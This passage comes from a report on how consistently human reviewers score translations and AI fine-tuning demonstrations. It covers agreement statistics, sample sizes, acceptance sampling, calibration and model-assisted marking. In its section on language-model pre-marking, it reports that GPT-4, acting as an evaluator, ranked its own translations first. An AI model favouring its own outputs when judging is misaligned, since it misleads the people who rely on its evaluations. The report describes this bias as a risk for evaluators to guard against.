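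Three other findings are hard to attribute to ambiguity in language. The paper makes an exception for trivial spelling errors, on the grounds that reviewers can measure them accurately, yet F1 for spelling was 0.14 on the 2023 data. Some reviewers may have classified the same mistake as another type, but a misspelt word doesn't have several valid interpretations. In Apple's data, agreement between the two readings of English-to-Hindi and English-to-Thai translations was near or below zero. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one reading than with the other, so the researchers suspect a problem with one of them. In the Russian study, people who took more time found several times as many errors in the same sentences.

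The Russian study also shows what a larger sample can't fix. Suppose one reviewer is on average 1 point per passage stricter than another, and that their judgements also differ at random by about 5 points on each passage. The random part of the gap between their averages shrinks with the square root of the number of passages:

| Passages | Random part of the gap | Constant part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
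| 25 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 1 |

Scoring more text removes the random part of the disagreement but not the difference in strictness between reviewers. The reviewers of the English-to-Russian human translation covered about 17,000 words of source text, well beyond any sample size the Council asks for, yet one group averaged 0.99 points per passage and another 9.38. That is roughly 28 and 270 points per 1,000 words, the unit the industry uses. A client who accepts 28 points might just pass the translation on the first group's scores but would reject it outright on the second group's.

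A tolerance of 10 points per 1,000 words therefore means little unless the parties also agree on how closely the reviewers will read. If a project sets its pass mark with one group of reviewers and later hires another, it would have to reset the mark or train the new group to the old standard.

### How much text does a score need?

Even if a reviewer never made a mistake, a short text's score would be unreliable, because the text contains few errors and their number depends partly on luck. A good translator can make two mistakes on one page and none on the next nine.

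*The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* divides samples into three ranges. It describes error scores as too uncertain below about 250 words, or one page, and recommends statistical quality control instead, which factories use to judge a large delivery from a small sample. It describes ordinary scoring as adequate from about 300 words. Above about 5,000 words, the rule that the number of tolerated errors grows in proportion to length no longer holds. Gladkoff and colleagues lowered that upper boundary to about 3,000 words in their 2025 paper on the logarithmic curve.

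The lower boundary is the one that matters for demonstrations, but the case for it is weak. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* states that statistical uncertainty and low agreement do little harm from about 300 words upward. But it also cites a result that scores vary too much below 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words, and warns that even a 2,000-word sample leaves significant uncertainty. These claims conflict if the aim is to judge a translator's general quality.

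The 200-sentence result comes from Gladkoff, Sorokina and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Translation Quality Evaluation (TQE)*. They began with a simple model in which each sentence either contains an error or doesn't, errors fall at random, and the reviewer finds them all. If a share p of all sentences contains an error and the reviewer reads n sentences, the 95% margin around the measured share is approximately:

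margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a very good translation with about one error per page, p is 0.07, or 7 faulty sentences in 100. The formula then gives these margins:

| Sentences read | Approximate words | Faulty sentences per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 250 | 7 ± 13 |
| 200 | 3,400 | 7 ± 3.5 |
| 625 | 10,600 | 7 ± 2 |
| 2,500 | 42,500 | 7 ± 1 |

To halve the margin, the reviewer has to read four times as much. The range in the first row extends below zero, which is impossible for a count of faulty sentences. Statisticians advise against using this formula for rare errors. Gladkoff and colleagues mention a better one, the Wilson interval, in the 2025 paper. If a reviewer finds one faulty sentence on a page of 15, the Wilson interval puts the text's error rate between about 1 and 30 faulty sentences in 100.

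The figure of 200 sentences came from a separate simulation of how much an editor would change a machine translation. Gladkoff and colleagues saw the margin widen quickly below that number. But a margin that follows a square root has no sharp bend, so 200 is a judgement about how much uncertainty is tolerable. The simulation also measured the amount of editing, not penalty points. It left out disagreement between editors, so the real uncertainty is greater. If errors cluster, for instance because several people translated different chapters, the sample has to be larger still.

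The Council's lower limit doesn't apply when the sample is the entire text. If a reviewer reads all of a 1,000-word translation, sampling adds no uncertainty about that translation, though the score remains an uncertain guide to the translator. Reviewers normally read all of a demonstration, so a short one adds sampling uncertainty only when the project is judging the writer rather than the answer.

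### One demonstration

Suppose a reviewer reads a 300-word demonstration and finds one error, a claim that seems exaggerated. The project allows 10 penalty points per 1,000 words, and the pass mark is 90.

| The reviewer's decision | Points per 1,000 words | Scaled score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major error | 16.7 | 83.3 | Fail |
| Minor error | 3.3 | 96.7 | Pass |
| No error | 0 | 100 | Pass |

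The grade depends on whether the reviewer marks the error as major. Under a logarithmic curve with the same shape as before, a project that allows 10 points in 1,000 words would allow 4.6 in 300, and the answer would still fail with a major error, scoring 89.1. Going by the 2023 translation data, the chance that a second reviewer would mark the same words as major is somewhat less than half. Reviewers of demonstrations may agree more or less often than that, but they would have to agree far more often for a score of 83.3 to be meaningful.

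Scores would be more reliable if they were averaged over more reviewers. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) cites an earlier study of translation ratings by non-experts, which concluded that each item needed at least 15 ratings before its average came close to the true score. Fewer ratings would presumably be enough with trained reviewers, but hardly any project could pay even five people to read every demonstration.

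For a single item, the reviewer's error marks are more useful than the score, because the writer makes the same correction whether the reviewer deducts 1 point or 5 for a claim. If the reviewer wants to reject the answer outright, the project can ask a second person one narrow question, such as whether the cited source exists. Two people are much more likely to agree on that than on a total score.

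### Forty demonstrations by one writer

A score is more informative when it covers many items. If a reviewer finds twelve major errors and no other errors in a writer's forty demonstrations of 300 words each, the total is 60 points in 12,000 words, or 5.0 points per 1,000 words.

Another forty demonstrations by the same writer would probably contain a different number of errors. If major errors are rare and independent of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of such events. Twelve observed errors are then compatible with a long-run average of between 6.2 and 21.0 errors in forty demonstrations, at 95% confidence. In penalty points, the interval runs from about 2.6 to 8.7 per 1,000 words. The same error rate in smaller and larger collections gives:

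| Demonstrations | Major errors | Points per 1,000 words | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5.0 | 1.0 to 14.6 |
| 40 | 12 | 5.0 | 2.6 to 8.7 |
| 160 | 48 | 5.0 | 3.7 to 6.6 |

Forty demonstrations are enough to be fairly confident that this writer meets a 10-point standard, but not to determine whether the writer meets a 5-point one.

Errors often aren't independent, though. A writer who misunderstands a subject may make several mistakes in the same answer. If the twelve errors came in six pairs, the reviewer would have observed only six independent events, and the interval would widen to about 1.8 to 10.9. The first project could then no longer be confident either. All of these intervals also assume that the reviewer's marks are correct and that the reviewer isn't unusually strict or lenient.

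Comparing two writers requires even more text. If one writer made 12 major errors and a second made 20 in the same number of words, the difference would be weak evidence that the second writer is worse, and it would be unfair to cut their pay over it. Two writers with the same underlying error rate would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

Managers can make such comparisons more precise by giving both writers the same prompts, so that neither gets an easier set. In a simulation based on translation data, *Experts, Errors, and Context* found that comparisons between two systems were more accurate when reviewers had rated the same sentences from both. Managers can also test whether a ranking of writers is stable without new reviews, by resampling the existing marks. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a study of how to evaluate several translations at once, tested its rankings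 this way on portions of the data from 10% to 90%. If the ranking changes whenever managers leave out half of the writers' demonstrations, they shouldn't base bonuses on it.

### A whole batch

A project that receives a thousand demonstrations from a supplier may only need to decide whether to accept the batch or send it back, not to score it. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends acceptance sampling, a statistical quality control method that the US military first used to check deliveries of equipment. The paper is about labelled data, but the method only requires that a reviewer can judge each item sound or faulty. A demonstration could count as faulty if the answer contains at least one major error.

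The project begins by choosing four numbers: a share of faulty items that it would be happy with, a share that it would find unacceptable, and the risks it will run of rejecting a good batch or accepting a bad one. From these, software calculates how many items to check and how many faults to allow. For example:

1. The project is happy with 2% faulty items and wants to reject a batch with 15%. It accepts a risk of 5% in each direction.
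2. A reviewer reads 40 demonstrations, chosen at random from the 1,000.
3. If at most two are faulty, the project accepts the batch. If three or more are faulty, it sends the whole batch back.

Under this plan, the project would wrongly reject a batch with 2% faulty items about 5% of the time, and would wrongly accept one with 15% faulty items about as often. Results are less predictable between these two limits. For example, a batch with 7% faulty items would pass 46% of the time. The project should consider this when choosing the limits.

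The method requires fewer checks because it doesn't estimate how many items are faulty. Klie and colleagues found that it can require up to 50% fewer than estimating the error rate, with similar statistical guarantees. A variant saves more checks when a batch is clearly good or bad, because the reviewer starts with a smaller sample and reads a second one only if the first is inconclusive.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the reviewer should draw whole demonstrations at random from the batch rather than read forty in a row by the same writer. It also assumes that the reviewer recognizes faulty items, and disagreement between reviewers undermines this assumption. If the reviewer overlooks half of the faulty items, a batch with 15% faulty items appears to have 7.5%, and the risk of accepting it rises from 5% to 41%. Reading more items in the same way wouldn't solve this,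 because the reviewer would still overlook half of the faulty ones. It may be better to spend the money on a second reading of the same forty.

A sample also cannot protect the project from rare but dangerous flaws. If 1% of the demonstrations contain a flaw such as a wrong dose, a random sample of forty misses all of them two times out of three. To find them, someone has to read every demonstration on a subject where a mistake could endanger a user.

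## What makes reviewers more consistent?

Reading more text doesn't help if a reviewer overlooks half the errors or marks more strictly than everyone else. Project managers try to prevent this by calibrating reviewers, which means training and checking them so that they apply the same standard. In a full programme, reviewers study guidelines with borderline examples, pass a qualifying test, grade a shared set of texts and discuss their differences. Managers then mix hidden check items into the normal work and watch for drift, a gradual change in how strictly someone marks. Researchers have tested parts of this programme, mostly on translations, and found modest gains. A short course on its own seems to achieve very little.

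### A course that reviewers passed

The translation company Unbabel introduced a new error typology in March 2022, and some of its reviewers kept choosing the wrong types. *Lessons Learned* (Lemos, 2023) describes a course meant to fix this. The course focused on types that reviewers often confused, such as mistranslation and unnatural flow, and explained each wrong answer. Reviewers could choose a version with 10 questions (about 15 minutes) or 17 questions (about 25 minutes). Unbabel sent the course to 16 reviewers who regularly made mistakes. Ten completed it, and Lemos compared the work of six of them before and after.

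None of the six reviewers got more than three questions wrong, and their comments on the course were very positive, but their marking hardly improved. One still rated spacing errors as major, and two still called errors critical without good reason. Another labelled every error a mistranslation both before and after the course, and Unbabel stopped using that reviewer. The clearest gain was in severity, where a reviewer who had rated the same currency mistake major in one place and minor in another stopped making severity mistakes after the course. That reviewer had missed only one question, but made more mistakes with mistranslation and punctuation afterwards.

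The study is good evidence that a reviewer can pass a quiz on the guidelines and still not apply them. It can't prove that training is useless, because it had only six participants and no comparison group, and the texts differed before and after. Lemos suggests several reasons for the result. Each example sentence in the course contained one error, while real translations contain several that interact. Reviewers took the course outside the tool in which they mark errors, and nobody told them afterwards which of their new marks were wrong. Some also had long-standing habits. Lemos recommends definitions that pop up while a reviewer is choosing an error type, along with regular personal feedback. Unbabel now gives the longer version to new reviewers, who may have less to unlearn.

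### An hour of training for novices

Mariana, Cox and Melby (2015), in *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework*, used nine reviewers who had no training in translation, and so no habits to unlearn. The reviewers were advanced students of French and a French teacher. They marked student translations of a 144-word news story, using error types matched to those of the American Translators Association's certification exam.

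The training took less than an hour. Each novice marked a practice translation and then went over any questions with the trainer. All nine then independently marked the same "anchor" translation, which gave the researchers a common point of comparison. Pairs of novices marked most of the other translations, and the pairings changed each time.

The novices gave the anchor an average score of 61.6%. Two certified translators with experience of exam grading gave it 66.9% and 58.3%, an average of 62.6%. The two averages are close, but they come from one short text, and the novices' individual scores varied much more than the experts' did. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the translations each novice received, the strictest novice averaged 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 9 and the most lenient 8.1. Each step on that scale covers about ten percentage points, so a student's result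 depended heavily on who marked the translation.

Most of the novices were at least consistent with themselves, which makes it possible to correct for their strictness. The researchers didn't test them before the hour of training, so nobody can tell how much of this consistency came from it.

The two experts agreed less than their scores suggest. Both scores are far below 82%, the level that the researchers treat as a fail in the exam, so both experts would have given a fail. But they didn't mark the same errors, so a student would have received a different list of corrections from each.

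### Checking marks that already exist

If reviewers mainly disagree because each overlooks things, a second look should help. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, tested this with professional translators who regularly mark errors. Each translator received news translations that already had error marks and could delete, change or add to them. The marks came from the same translator's earlier reading, from a colleague or from an automatic system, and the translators didn't know which. For Chinese to English, they did the following, as a percentage of the existing marks:

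| Source of the existing marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | New marks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 11% | 8% | 81% | 30% |
| A colleague | 25% | 13% | 62% | 59% |
| An automatic system | 29% | 23% | 48% | 174% |

Translators who rechecked their own work kept most of their marks and added 30% more. The main benefit of the second look was finding errors they had missed.

A second look also increased agreement between reviewers. The researchers compared marks from people who had not seen each other's work, using a character-level F1 that gives half credit when two reviewers mark the same characters but disagree about severity. For Chinese to English, the score was about 0.31 when each reviewer had read the text once, and up to 0.37 when both sets of marks had gone through a second look. For English to German, it rose from 0.32 to as much as 0.39. These gains are small,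 and most of the disagreement remains.

Second readers are worse at removing false marks than at adding missing ones. Riley and colleagues added false "major error" marks to randomly chosen words that no earlier reviewer had marked. They expected the translators to reject almost all of these marks, but the translators left 13% unchanged in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German. One translator left 79%. The test used only one document in each language pair, but it suggests that some people defer to the marks they are supposed to check. A demonstration writer could then lose points for a sound sentence because two reviewers appeared to agree that it was wrong.

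A second reading also uses money that could pay for grading more texts. In simulations with a fixed budget, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* found that rankings of translation systems were more stable when one reviewer marked each document than when two reviewers both marked half as many documents. For comparing writers, the money is therefore probably better spent on grading more demonstrations than on second readings. Second readings make more sense for the shared texts on which a project trains its reviewers, and for subjects where a missed error could hurt someone.

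### Two texts on one screen

Reviewers may also be more consistent if they can compare two translations. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators assess the same translations in three ways: one at a time with MQM, two side by side with MQM, and two side by side, choosing only the better one. Three translators assessed each item, and Krippendorff's alpha measured how much the translators agreed on which translation in a pair was better, or whether the two were equal.

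| | One at a time | Side by side, errors marked | Side by side, no marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Even the best figure is far below the usual minimum of 0.667. Side-by-side review had a larger effect on how consistent each translator was from one text to the next. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, a translator marked it the same way 27% of the time after seeing them separately and 68% of the time after seeing them side by side. For English to German, the share rose from 45% to 79%. It also rose for translations that never appeared on the same screen, from 27% to 47% for Chinese to English and from 46% to 64% for English to German, so the comparisons may have sharpened the translators' standards more generally.

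Marking errors in translations side by side took about 20% more time per translation than marking one translation at a time. Choosing the better translation took about 60% less time, but it doesn't show the writer what to correct.

Demonstrations would probably benefit less, because Song and colleagues found smaller gains in consistency when two translations had less wording in common, and two people who answer the same prompt may not share a single sentence. Most projects also buy only one answer per prompt. The method looks most useful in training, where a manager can show a reviewer two answers with the same fault and ask why one lost 5 points and the other lost 1.

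A simpler method is to give one reviewer all the answers to a prompt, even if they appear one at a time, so that a strict reviewer is equally harsh on every competitor. In the simulations in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, a repeated English-to-German study was about twice as likely to confirm the first one's ranking when translations were assigned this way rather than at random.

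### Correcting for strict and lenient reviewers

If a project knows how strict its reviewers are, it can adjust their scores afterwards. The simplest method is the z-score:

z = (score − reviewer's average) ÷ standard deviation of the reviewer's scores

Suppose a strict reviewer gives 12 penalty points on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and a lenient one gives 6, with a standard deviation of 2. An answer given 16 points by the strict reviewer and one given 8 by the lenient reviewer both get a z-score of 1, so the method treats them as equally bad.

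This assumes that both reviewers received work of about the same quality. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* recommends z-scores only weakly, because they helped most in studies with badly distributed work and less in well-designed ones. Riley and colleagues also cite Knowles (2021), who says normalization can do harm in the wrong setting.

That could happen with demonstrations if two equally strict reviewers specialize, with one grading experienced writers, who average 4 error points per 1,000 words, and the other grading beginners, who average 12. Subtracting each reviewer's average gives both groups a mean of zero, so the beginners look as good as the experienced writers. Z-scores also can't replace a pass mark, since even a terrible batch has an average of zero, and they don't distinguish a lenient reviewer from one who doesn't notice errors.

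Language testers often use a more careful method, the many-facet Rasch model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to people's grades of AI-written summaries. In slightly simplified notation, the model is:

log(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a reviewer gives a text grade k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the grade just below. θ is the quality of the text, δ is how hard it is to do well on the criterion, and ρ is the reviewer's strictness. The threshold τₖ reflects how reluctant the reviewer is to move up to grade k. If an average reviewer is equally likely to call an answer "good" or "fair", a reviewer one unit stricter, choosing between the same two grades, will call it "good" only 27% of the time.

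Software estimates these quantities together from the full set of grades. Unlike a z-score, the model doesn't require every reviewer to receive equally good work, because it can estimate strictness from texts that several reviewers have graded. The reviewers' assignments therefore have to overlap. If two groups of reviewers never grade the same texts, the model can't distinguish strict reviewers with good writers from lenient reviewers with bad ones.

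The model also needs grades rather than penalty points, so Mariana and colleagues sorted their percentage scores into ten bands before using it. The model then produced a "fair average" for each translation, the score a reviewer of average strictness would have given.

The correction can change how systems rank. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analyzed 6,312 ratings that 15 people gave to summaries from 19 sources. Three of the raters were mostly lenient and three mostly strict, and one of the strict raters also avoided the ends of the scale. On the raw averages, T5 scored highest among the models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries.

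The new order isn't necessarily closer to the truth. The researchers couldn't estimate the model for all the sources at once, so they fitted it to each source separately, which makes it hard to be sure that the adjusted scores share a scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a simpler version to summaries, with the same thresholds for all raters. This version has fewer quantities to estimate, which would suit a project with few shared texts, but it can't detect a reviewer who avoids extreme grades.

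No such model can recover an error that the reviewer missed. It also changes only the score, so how many complaints the writer gets still depends on how strict the reviewer was. Correcting scores this way seems reasonable for comparing writers over many demonstrations, but not for deciding whether to reject a single answer.

### Letting a language model mark first

Finding errors takes most of a reviewer's time, so a project might have a language model mark them first. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan tried this in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), with 21 professional translators reviewing English-to-German translations. A system based on GPT-4 marked likely errors. The translators corrected its marks and then scored each passage themselves, as in ordinary ESA.

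| | ESA | ESA with the model's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Time per passage | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Correlation between two reviewers' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between a reviewer's scores two months apart | 0.22 | 0.49 |

Time per error fell by more than half because reviewers had more marks, many of which they only had to accept. Time per passage, which determines the cost, fell by only a tenth.

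The higher agreement is harder to interpret. Two people who start from the same marks aren't independent, so they could agree more without either being right more often. To test for deference, Zouhar and colleagues damaged some translations and left the damage unmarked. Reviewers with the model's help marked the damage 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without, so they were evidently still reading. But they were less likely to give the damaged version a lower score than the original (76% against 86%). They also trusted the model less after it failed, accepting 84% of its marks in the document just before a damaged one and 73% in the document just after.

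When the model marked nothing in a passage, the reviewers added nothing almost 90% of the time. Zouhar and colleagues concluded that the model rarely missed errors and that a project could skip such passages, saving up to 24% of the budget. The results of Riley and colleagues cast doubt on this. They used translations from the same competition, and one of their two automatic systems was the same GPT-4 method. Their translators found 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems did, and when correcting the systems' marks, they added about two new marks for every existing one. The model may have seemed thorough to Zouhar's reviewers, who found one error in every two passages, because they looked less hard than Riley's translators did.

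Automatic marks still helped these more careful translators. Their own marks came closer to the versions that people had checked twice, and they needed 12% less time for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German.

Almaghout and colleagues tested models newer than GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models including Qwen3.5, and found that they matched human reviewers' error marks less closely than the reviewers matched each other's. On the 2023 translations, two human reviewers reached an F1 of 0.51 for overlapping marks, while the models reached between 0.39 and 0.44 with the humans. On the ESA data from 2025, humans reached 0.45 and the models about 0.30. The models were especially poor at minor errors. Their overall scores were closer to people's. Across 44 combinations of language pair and type of text, Gemini agreed with the human reviewers significantly better than they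 agreed with each other in 8, and significantly worse in 20. Stronger models are now available, so a project should test a current one on its own material before adopting or rejecting it.

Models also differ in strictness. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed language models on a strictness scale calibrated on people who rated hate speech. Every model flagged content more readily than the median person, and models from the same company could differ widely. Changing models halfway through a project may therefore shift the scores even if the demonstrations and reviewers stay the same.

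The model may also favour its own kind of writing. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, GPT-4's marks ranked its own translations first, whether or not humans had corrected the marks. This matters for human-written demonstrations because a writer may secretly have used a model, and a reviewing model from the same family might overlook its faults.

Projects can reduce deference to a model by showing annotators its suggestions only after they have made their own judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labels for people's characteristics, used this order. After annotating more than 10,000 texts, nearly all the labels the annotators had assigned were right, but for many labels they had missed about half the cases. The model found some of these. The researchers calculated this on texts where the annotators and the model had disagreed, so the overall share of misses was probably lower. Thellmann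 and colleagues also compared models' suggestions with marks that people had already made. This order gives up most of the time savings, but it keeps the first reading independent.

### A calibration procedure for demonstrations

No one appears to have tested a full calibration programme on reviewers of human-written demonstrations. The evidence from translation suggests something like this:

1. **Write guidelines around borderline pairs.** In the credit card answer, the claim that paying only the minimum won't increase the interest is a major error, because the user may act on it. If the writer had said that the savings earn £82 instead of £80, the error would be minor. Two such examples side by side explain the boundary better than a definition.
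2. **Test new reviewers on whole demonstrations.** Each should contain several faults of different kinds, and some should contain none. Reviewers should mark them in the tool they will use at work.
3. **Have everyone grade a shared set alone, then discuss it.** Twenty demonstrations might be enough to start with. A subject expert settles questions of fact, and the group adds each decision to the guidelines, with the reason.
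4. **Build overlap into the normal work.** If a second reviewer independently grades one demonstration in ten, reviewing costs rise by about 10%. The pairs should change, so that the project can compare everyone's strictness.
5. **Hide check items.** These are demonstrations with known faults. Reviewers who check existing marks should also meet some false ones, since a person who accepts every mark would otherwise look reliable.
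6. **Return mistakes quickly.** Reviewers need to see which of their own marks were wrong and why.
7. **Repeat old items to detect drift.** If a reviewer gave a set of answers 9 points per 1,000 words in January and gives the same answers 13 in June, the reviewer's standard has changed, because the answers haven't.
8. **Show model suggestions last.** The reviewer submits a first set of marks, and only then sees what the model would add.

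A handful of check items is too few to judge a reviewer on. A reviewer who finds 8 of 10 planted errors may have a true detection rate from 49% to 94%, at 95% confidence. For a reviewer who finds 40 of 50, the range narrows to 67% to 89%. Collecting 50 results takes time, so in the first weeks the check items are better for feedback than for dismissals.

### When reviewers agree and are wrong

Calibration teaches reviewers a shared standard, which may be mistaken. Suppose the person leading the calibration discussions believes that every answer about health must tell the user to see a doctor, although the specification doesn't require it. The reviewers learn to mark the missing advice as an error. They agree more often, but the trained model learns to recommend a doctor even for minor injuries such as a paper cut.

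All four models tested by Almaghout and colleagues made the same mistake. They gave high scores to translations in the wrong variety of Arabic, even though they, like the human reviewers, had been told to give these zero. Adding a fifth model as a tie-breaker would probably not have helped.

Agreement statistics can't reveal such errors. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, from NCIEA, a US organization that advises on school tests, argues that these statistics don't establish the amount or type of inaccuracy in a set of scores. It recommends controls before, during and after scoring. As an added control, a demonstration project could have an expert who took no part in the discussions check a sample of the work, including answers that every reviewer passed.

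Higher agreement can even mean that a project finds fewer errors. In this invented example, two reviewers read the same demonstrations, which contain 20 errors that an outside expert has confirmed, and neither reviewer makes a false mark:

| | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found by reviewer A | 12 | 11 |
| Errors found by reviewer B | 12 | 11 |
| Errors found by both | 6 | 10 |
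| F1 between the reviewers | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Errors found by at least one | 18 | 12 |

Calibration has led the two reviewers to notice the same things. That may be acceptable if the project wants comparable scores from a single reviewer. To catch dangerous advice, though, it would do better with two reviewers who notice different things, provided they agree on how serious each error is once one of them has pointed it out.

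## Do reviewers agree when they grade open-ended answers?

Translation reviewers had a source text to check against, but they matched only about half of each other's error marks. Developers publish much higher agreement figures for fine-tuning data, often above 0.9, even though reviewers of demonstrations have no source text. Much of the difference probably comes from how the developers calculate agreement and how few bad items their reviewers see.

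### The closest precedent

Multi-SFT is a collection of 502,818 prompts and answers in five European languages, most of which models translated or wrote. Baiamonte and colleagues had two reviewers independently grade a sample of at least 50 items from each dataset in each language. The reviewers were advanced students or graduates in linguistics and related fields, and they didn't know how each item had been made. They used four grades:

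- A: correct and complete.
- B: generally correct, with minor issues such as a small omission or a slight inaccuracy.
- C: major problems that make the answer less useful for training.
- D: irrelevant or unusable.

Reviewers who gave a B, C or D also had to choose one or more error types, such as hallucination, format error or unnatural phrasing, from a fixed list. The grade was not calculated from the errors, so the scheme is closer to ESA than to MQM.

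Agreement was at least 0.87 in every dataset and language, but that counts A and B as the same grade. Reviewers often gave a B when they couldn't decide whether an answer was correct or seriously flawed, so the distinction between A and B was unstable. Merging the two grades made the comparison more robust.

Merging A and B into a single pass is reasonable if the only goal is to decide which answers to keep, but it hides minor errors. Suppose one reviewer gives an answer an A, while another gives it a B for a clumsy sentence and a wrong date. The calculation counts this as perfect agreement. If reviewers used B for doubtful cases, some of the merged passes were also answers that a reviewer had nearly rejected. The paper doesn't report how the passes divided between A and B, or how often two reviewers chose the same error type, so its figures are evidence about which answers are usable, but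 not about which faults they contain.

### Agreeing on 94% of items and on none of the bad ones

Suppose two reviewers each read 100 demonstrations and reject three, but never the same three. Both pass 94 items and they disagree about six, so raw agreement is 94%. Chance-corrected measures start from that figure and subtract the agreement that guesswork would produce:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

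Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both use this formula, but they estimate chance agreement in different ways.

Cohen's kappa compares the reviewers' observed agreement, here 0.94, with the agreement expected if each reviewer passed and rejected items at random, at their usual rate. Both pass 97% of items, so they would agree by chance on 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9418 of them. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.9418) ÷ (1 − 0.9418), or about −0.03, which is slightly worse than chance.

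**Gwet's AC1** assumes that reviewers guess on only some items, and estimates that share from how evenly the grades are split. An even split would allow for guessing on every item. Here the estimated share is 4 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.1164, or about 12% of the items. Two reviewers guessing between pass and reject agree half the time, so chance agreement is half that share, or 0.0582. AC1 is (0.94 − 0.0582) ÷ (1 − 0.0582), or about 0.94.

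Agreement on the same 100 decisions looks nearly as bad as possible under kappa and nearly perfect under AC1. Kappa seems too strict, since the reviewers agreed that 94 answers were fine. But AC1 is too lenient for a project that hires reviewers to find bad answers. If each reviewer had rejected three answers at random without reading any, there would have been a 91% chance that their choices didn't overlap, which would give the same AC1 of 0.94.

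Baiamonte and colleagues used AC2, which extends AC1 to ordered grades by giving partial credit for near misses. Their scale had three grades: pass (A or B), C and D. With quadratic weights, a disagreement of one grade counts as three-quarters of an agreement, and only a pass against a D counts as a complete disagreement. If one reviewer had given a pass and the other a C on all six disputed items in the example, weighted agreement would be 0.94 + (0.06 × 0.75) = 0.985. Chance agreement is again 0.0582, so AC2 would be 0.98, even though the reviewers still haven't agreed on any bad item.

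It is possible to work backwards from the published figures to see roughly what happened in each sample of 50:

| Sample | Average pass rate | AC2 | Items that both reviewers rejected | Items that only one rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, German | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions with constraints, Italian | 72% | 0.94 | 11 to 13 | 2 to 6 |
| Instructions with constraints, French | 80% | 0.88 | 2 to 5 | 10 to 16 |

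In the German sample the reviewers rejected nothing, so the perfect score doesn't show whether they could recognize a bad answer. The Italian sample had the most rejections and is the study's best evidence that reviewers agreed about bad answers. In the French sample, each reviewer rejected ten items on average. If they had chosen those ten at random, they would have had about two in common, which is consistent with the figures. A coefficient of 0.88 is therefore possible even without real agreement about what to reject.

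Other projects have also reported agreement both with and without a correction for chance. For *Exposía* (2026), two instructors independently graded students' research proposals. On two criteria about the proposals' metadata, their weighted agreement was 0.83, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.00. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), two annotators agreed 98.99% of the time on whether a rare label applied, but kappa was close to zero.

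A project can avoid most of this confusion by publishing four counts: answers both reviewers passed, answers both rejected, answers only the first rejected, and answers only the second rejected. It can also calculate F1 for just the rejections, which in the invented example is 0 ÷ 6, or zero. Adding more bad answers to the shared set would help too, since nobody can measure agreement about faults on a set with hardly any.

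### An audit that nearly everything passed

The same problem affects an audit in *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of models that search the web and write reports. Models made all the training tasks, and people then checked a random sample of the final fine-tuning data. Ten annotators inspected 100 tasks with verifiable answers, each of which could take more than an hour. Five others inspected 100 open-ended tasks, judging each task, its grading criteria and the finished report.

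Before the audit, the annotators graded a small shared set to align their standards, and agreement exceeded 95% on every criterion. In the audit, between 96% and 100% of items passed each criterion. If two annotators each failed a random 2% of items, they would agree on about 96% of them. The paper doesn't give the pass rate for the shared set, so we can't correct its agreement figure for chance. If the shared set resembled the rest of the data, annotators who failed a few items at random would have agreed about as often.

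The annotators probably weren't careless, because they found specific faults. Two open-ended tasks were underspecified, one report left out key criteria and another repeated paragraphs. These findings are better evidence of careful reading than the agreement figure, but we can't tell from them how many faults the annotators missed. A pass rate of 98 out of 100 is remarkably high for a standard that required correct, comprehensive and coherent writing with good citations. Even if the annotators missed nothing, two failures in 100 reports are consistent with a true failure rate from 0.2% to 7%.

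Xie and colleagues also compared 110 verdicts from their automatic evaluators with people's verdicts. The verdicts matched in 108 cases, and in the other two the automatic evaluators accepted wrong answers. Knowing the direction of the errors is more useful than the percentage alone, because a project that wants clean training data should worry more about wrongly accepted answers than wrongly rejected ones.

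### Clear mistakes and judgements of helpfulness

People can agree closely when the question is whether an answer contains a definite mistake. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, built a test called ReaLMistake from 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The three tasks leave little room for taste: writing a mathematics problem that meets a list of requirements, checking a claim against supplied evidence, and deciding whether a factual question can be answered. An answer counted as wrong if it contained invalid reasoning, broke an explicit requirement, contradicted the supplied text or got a fact wrong.

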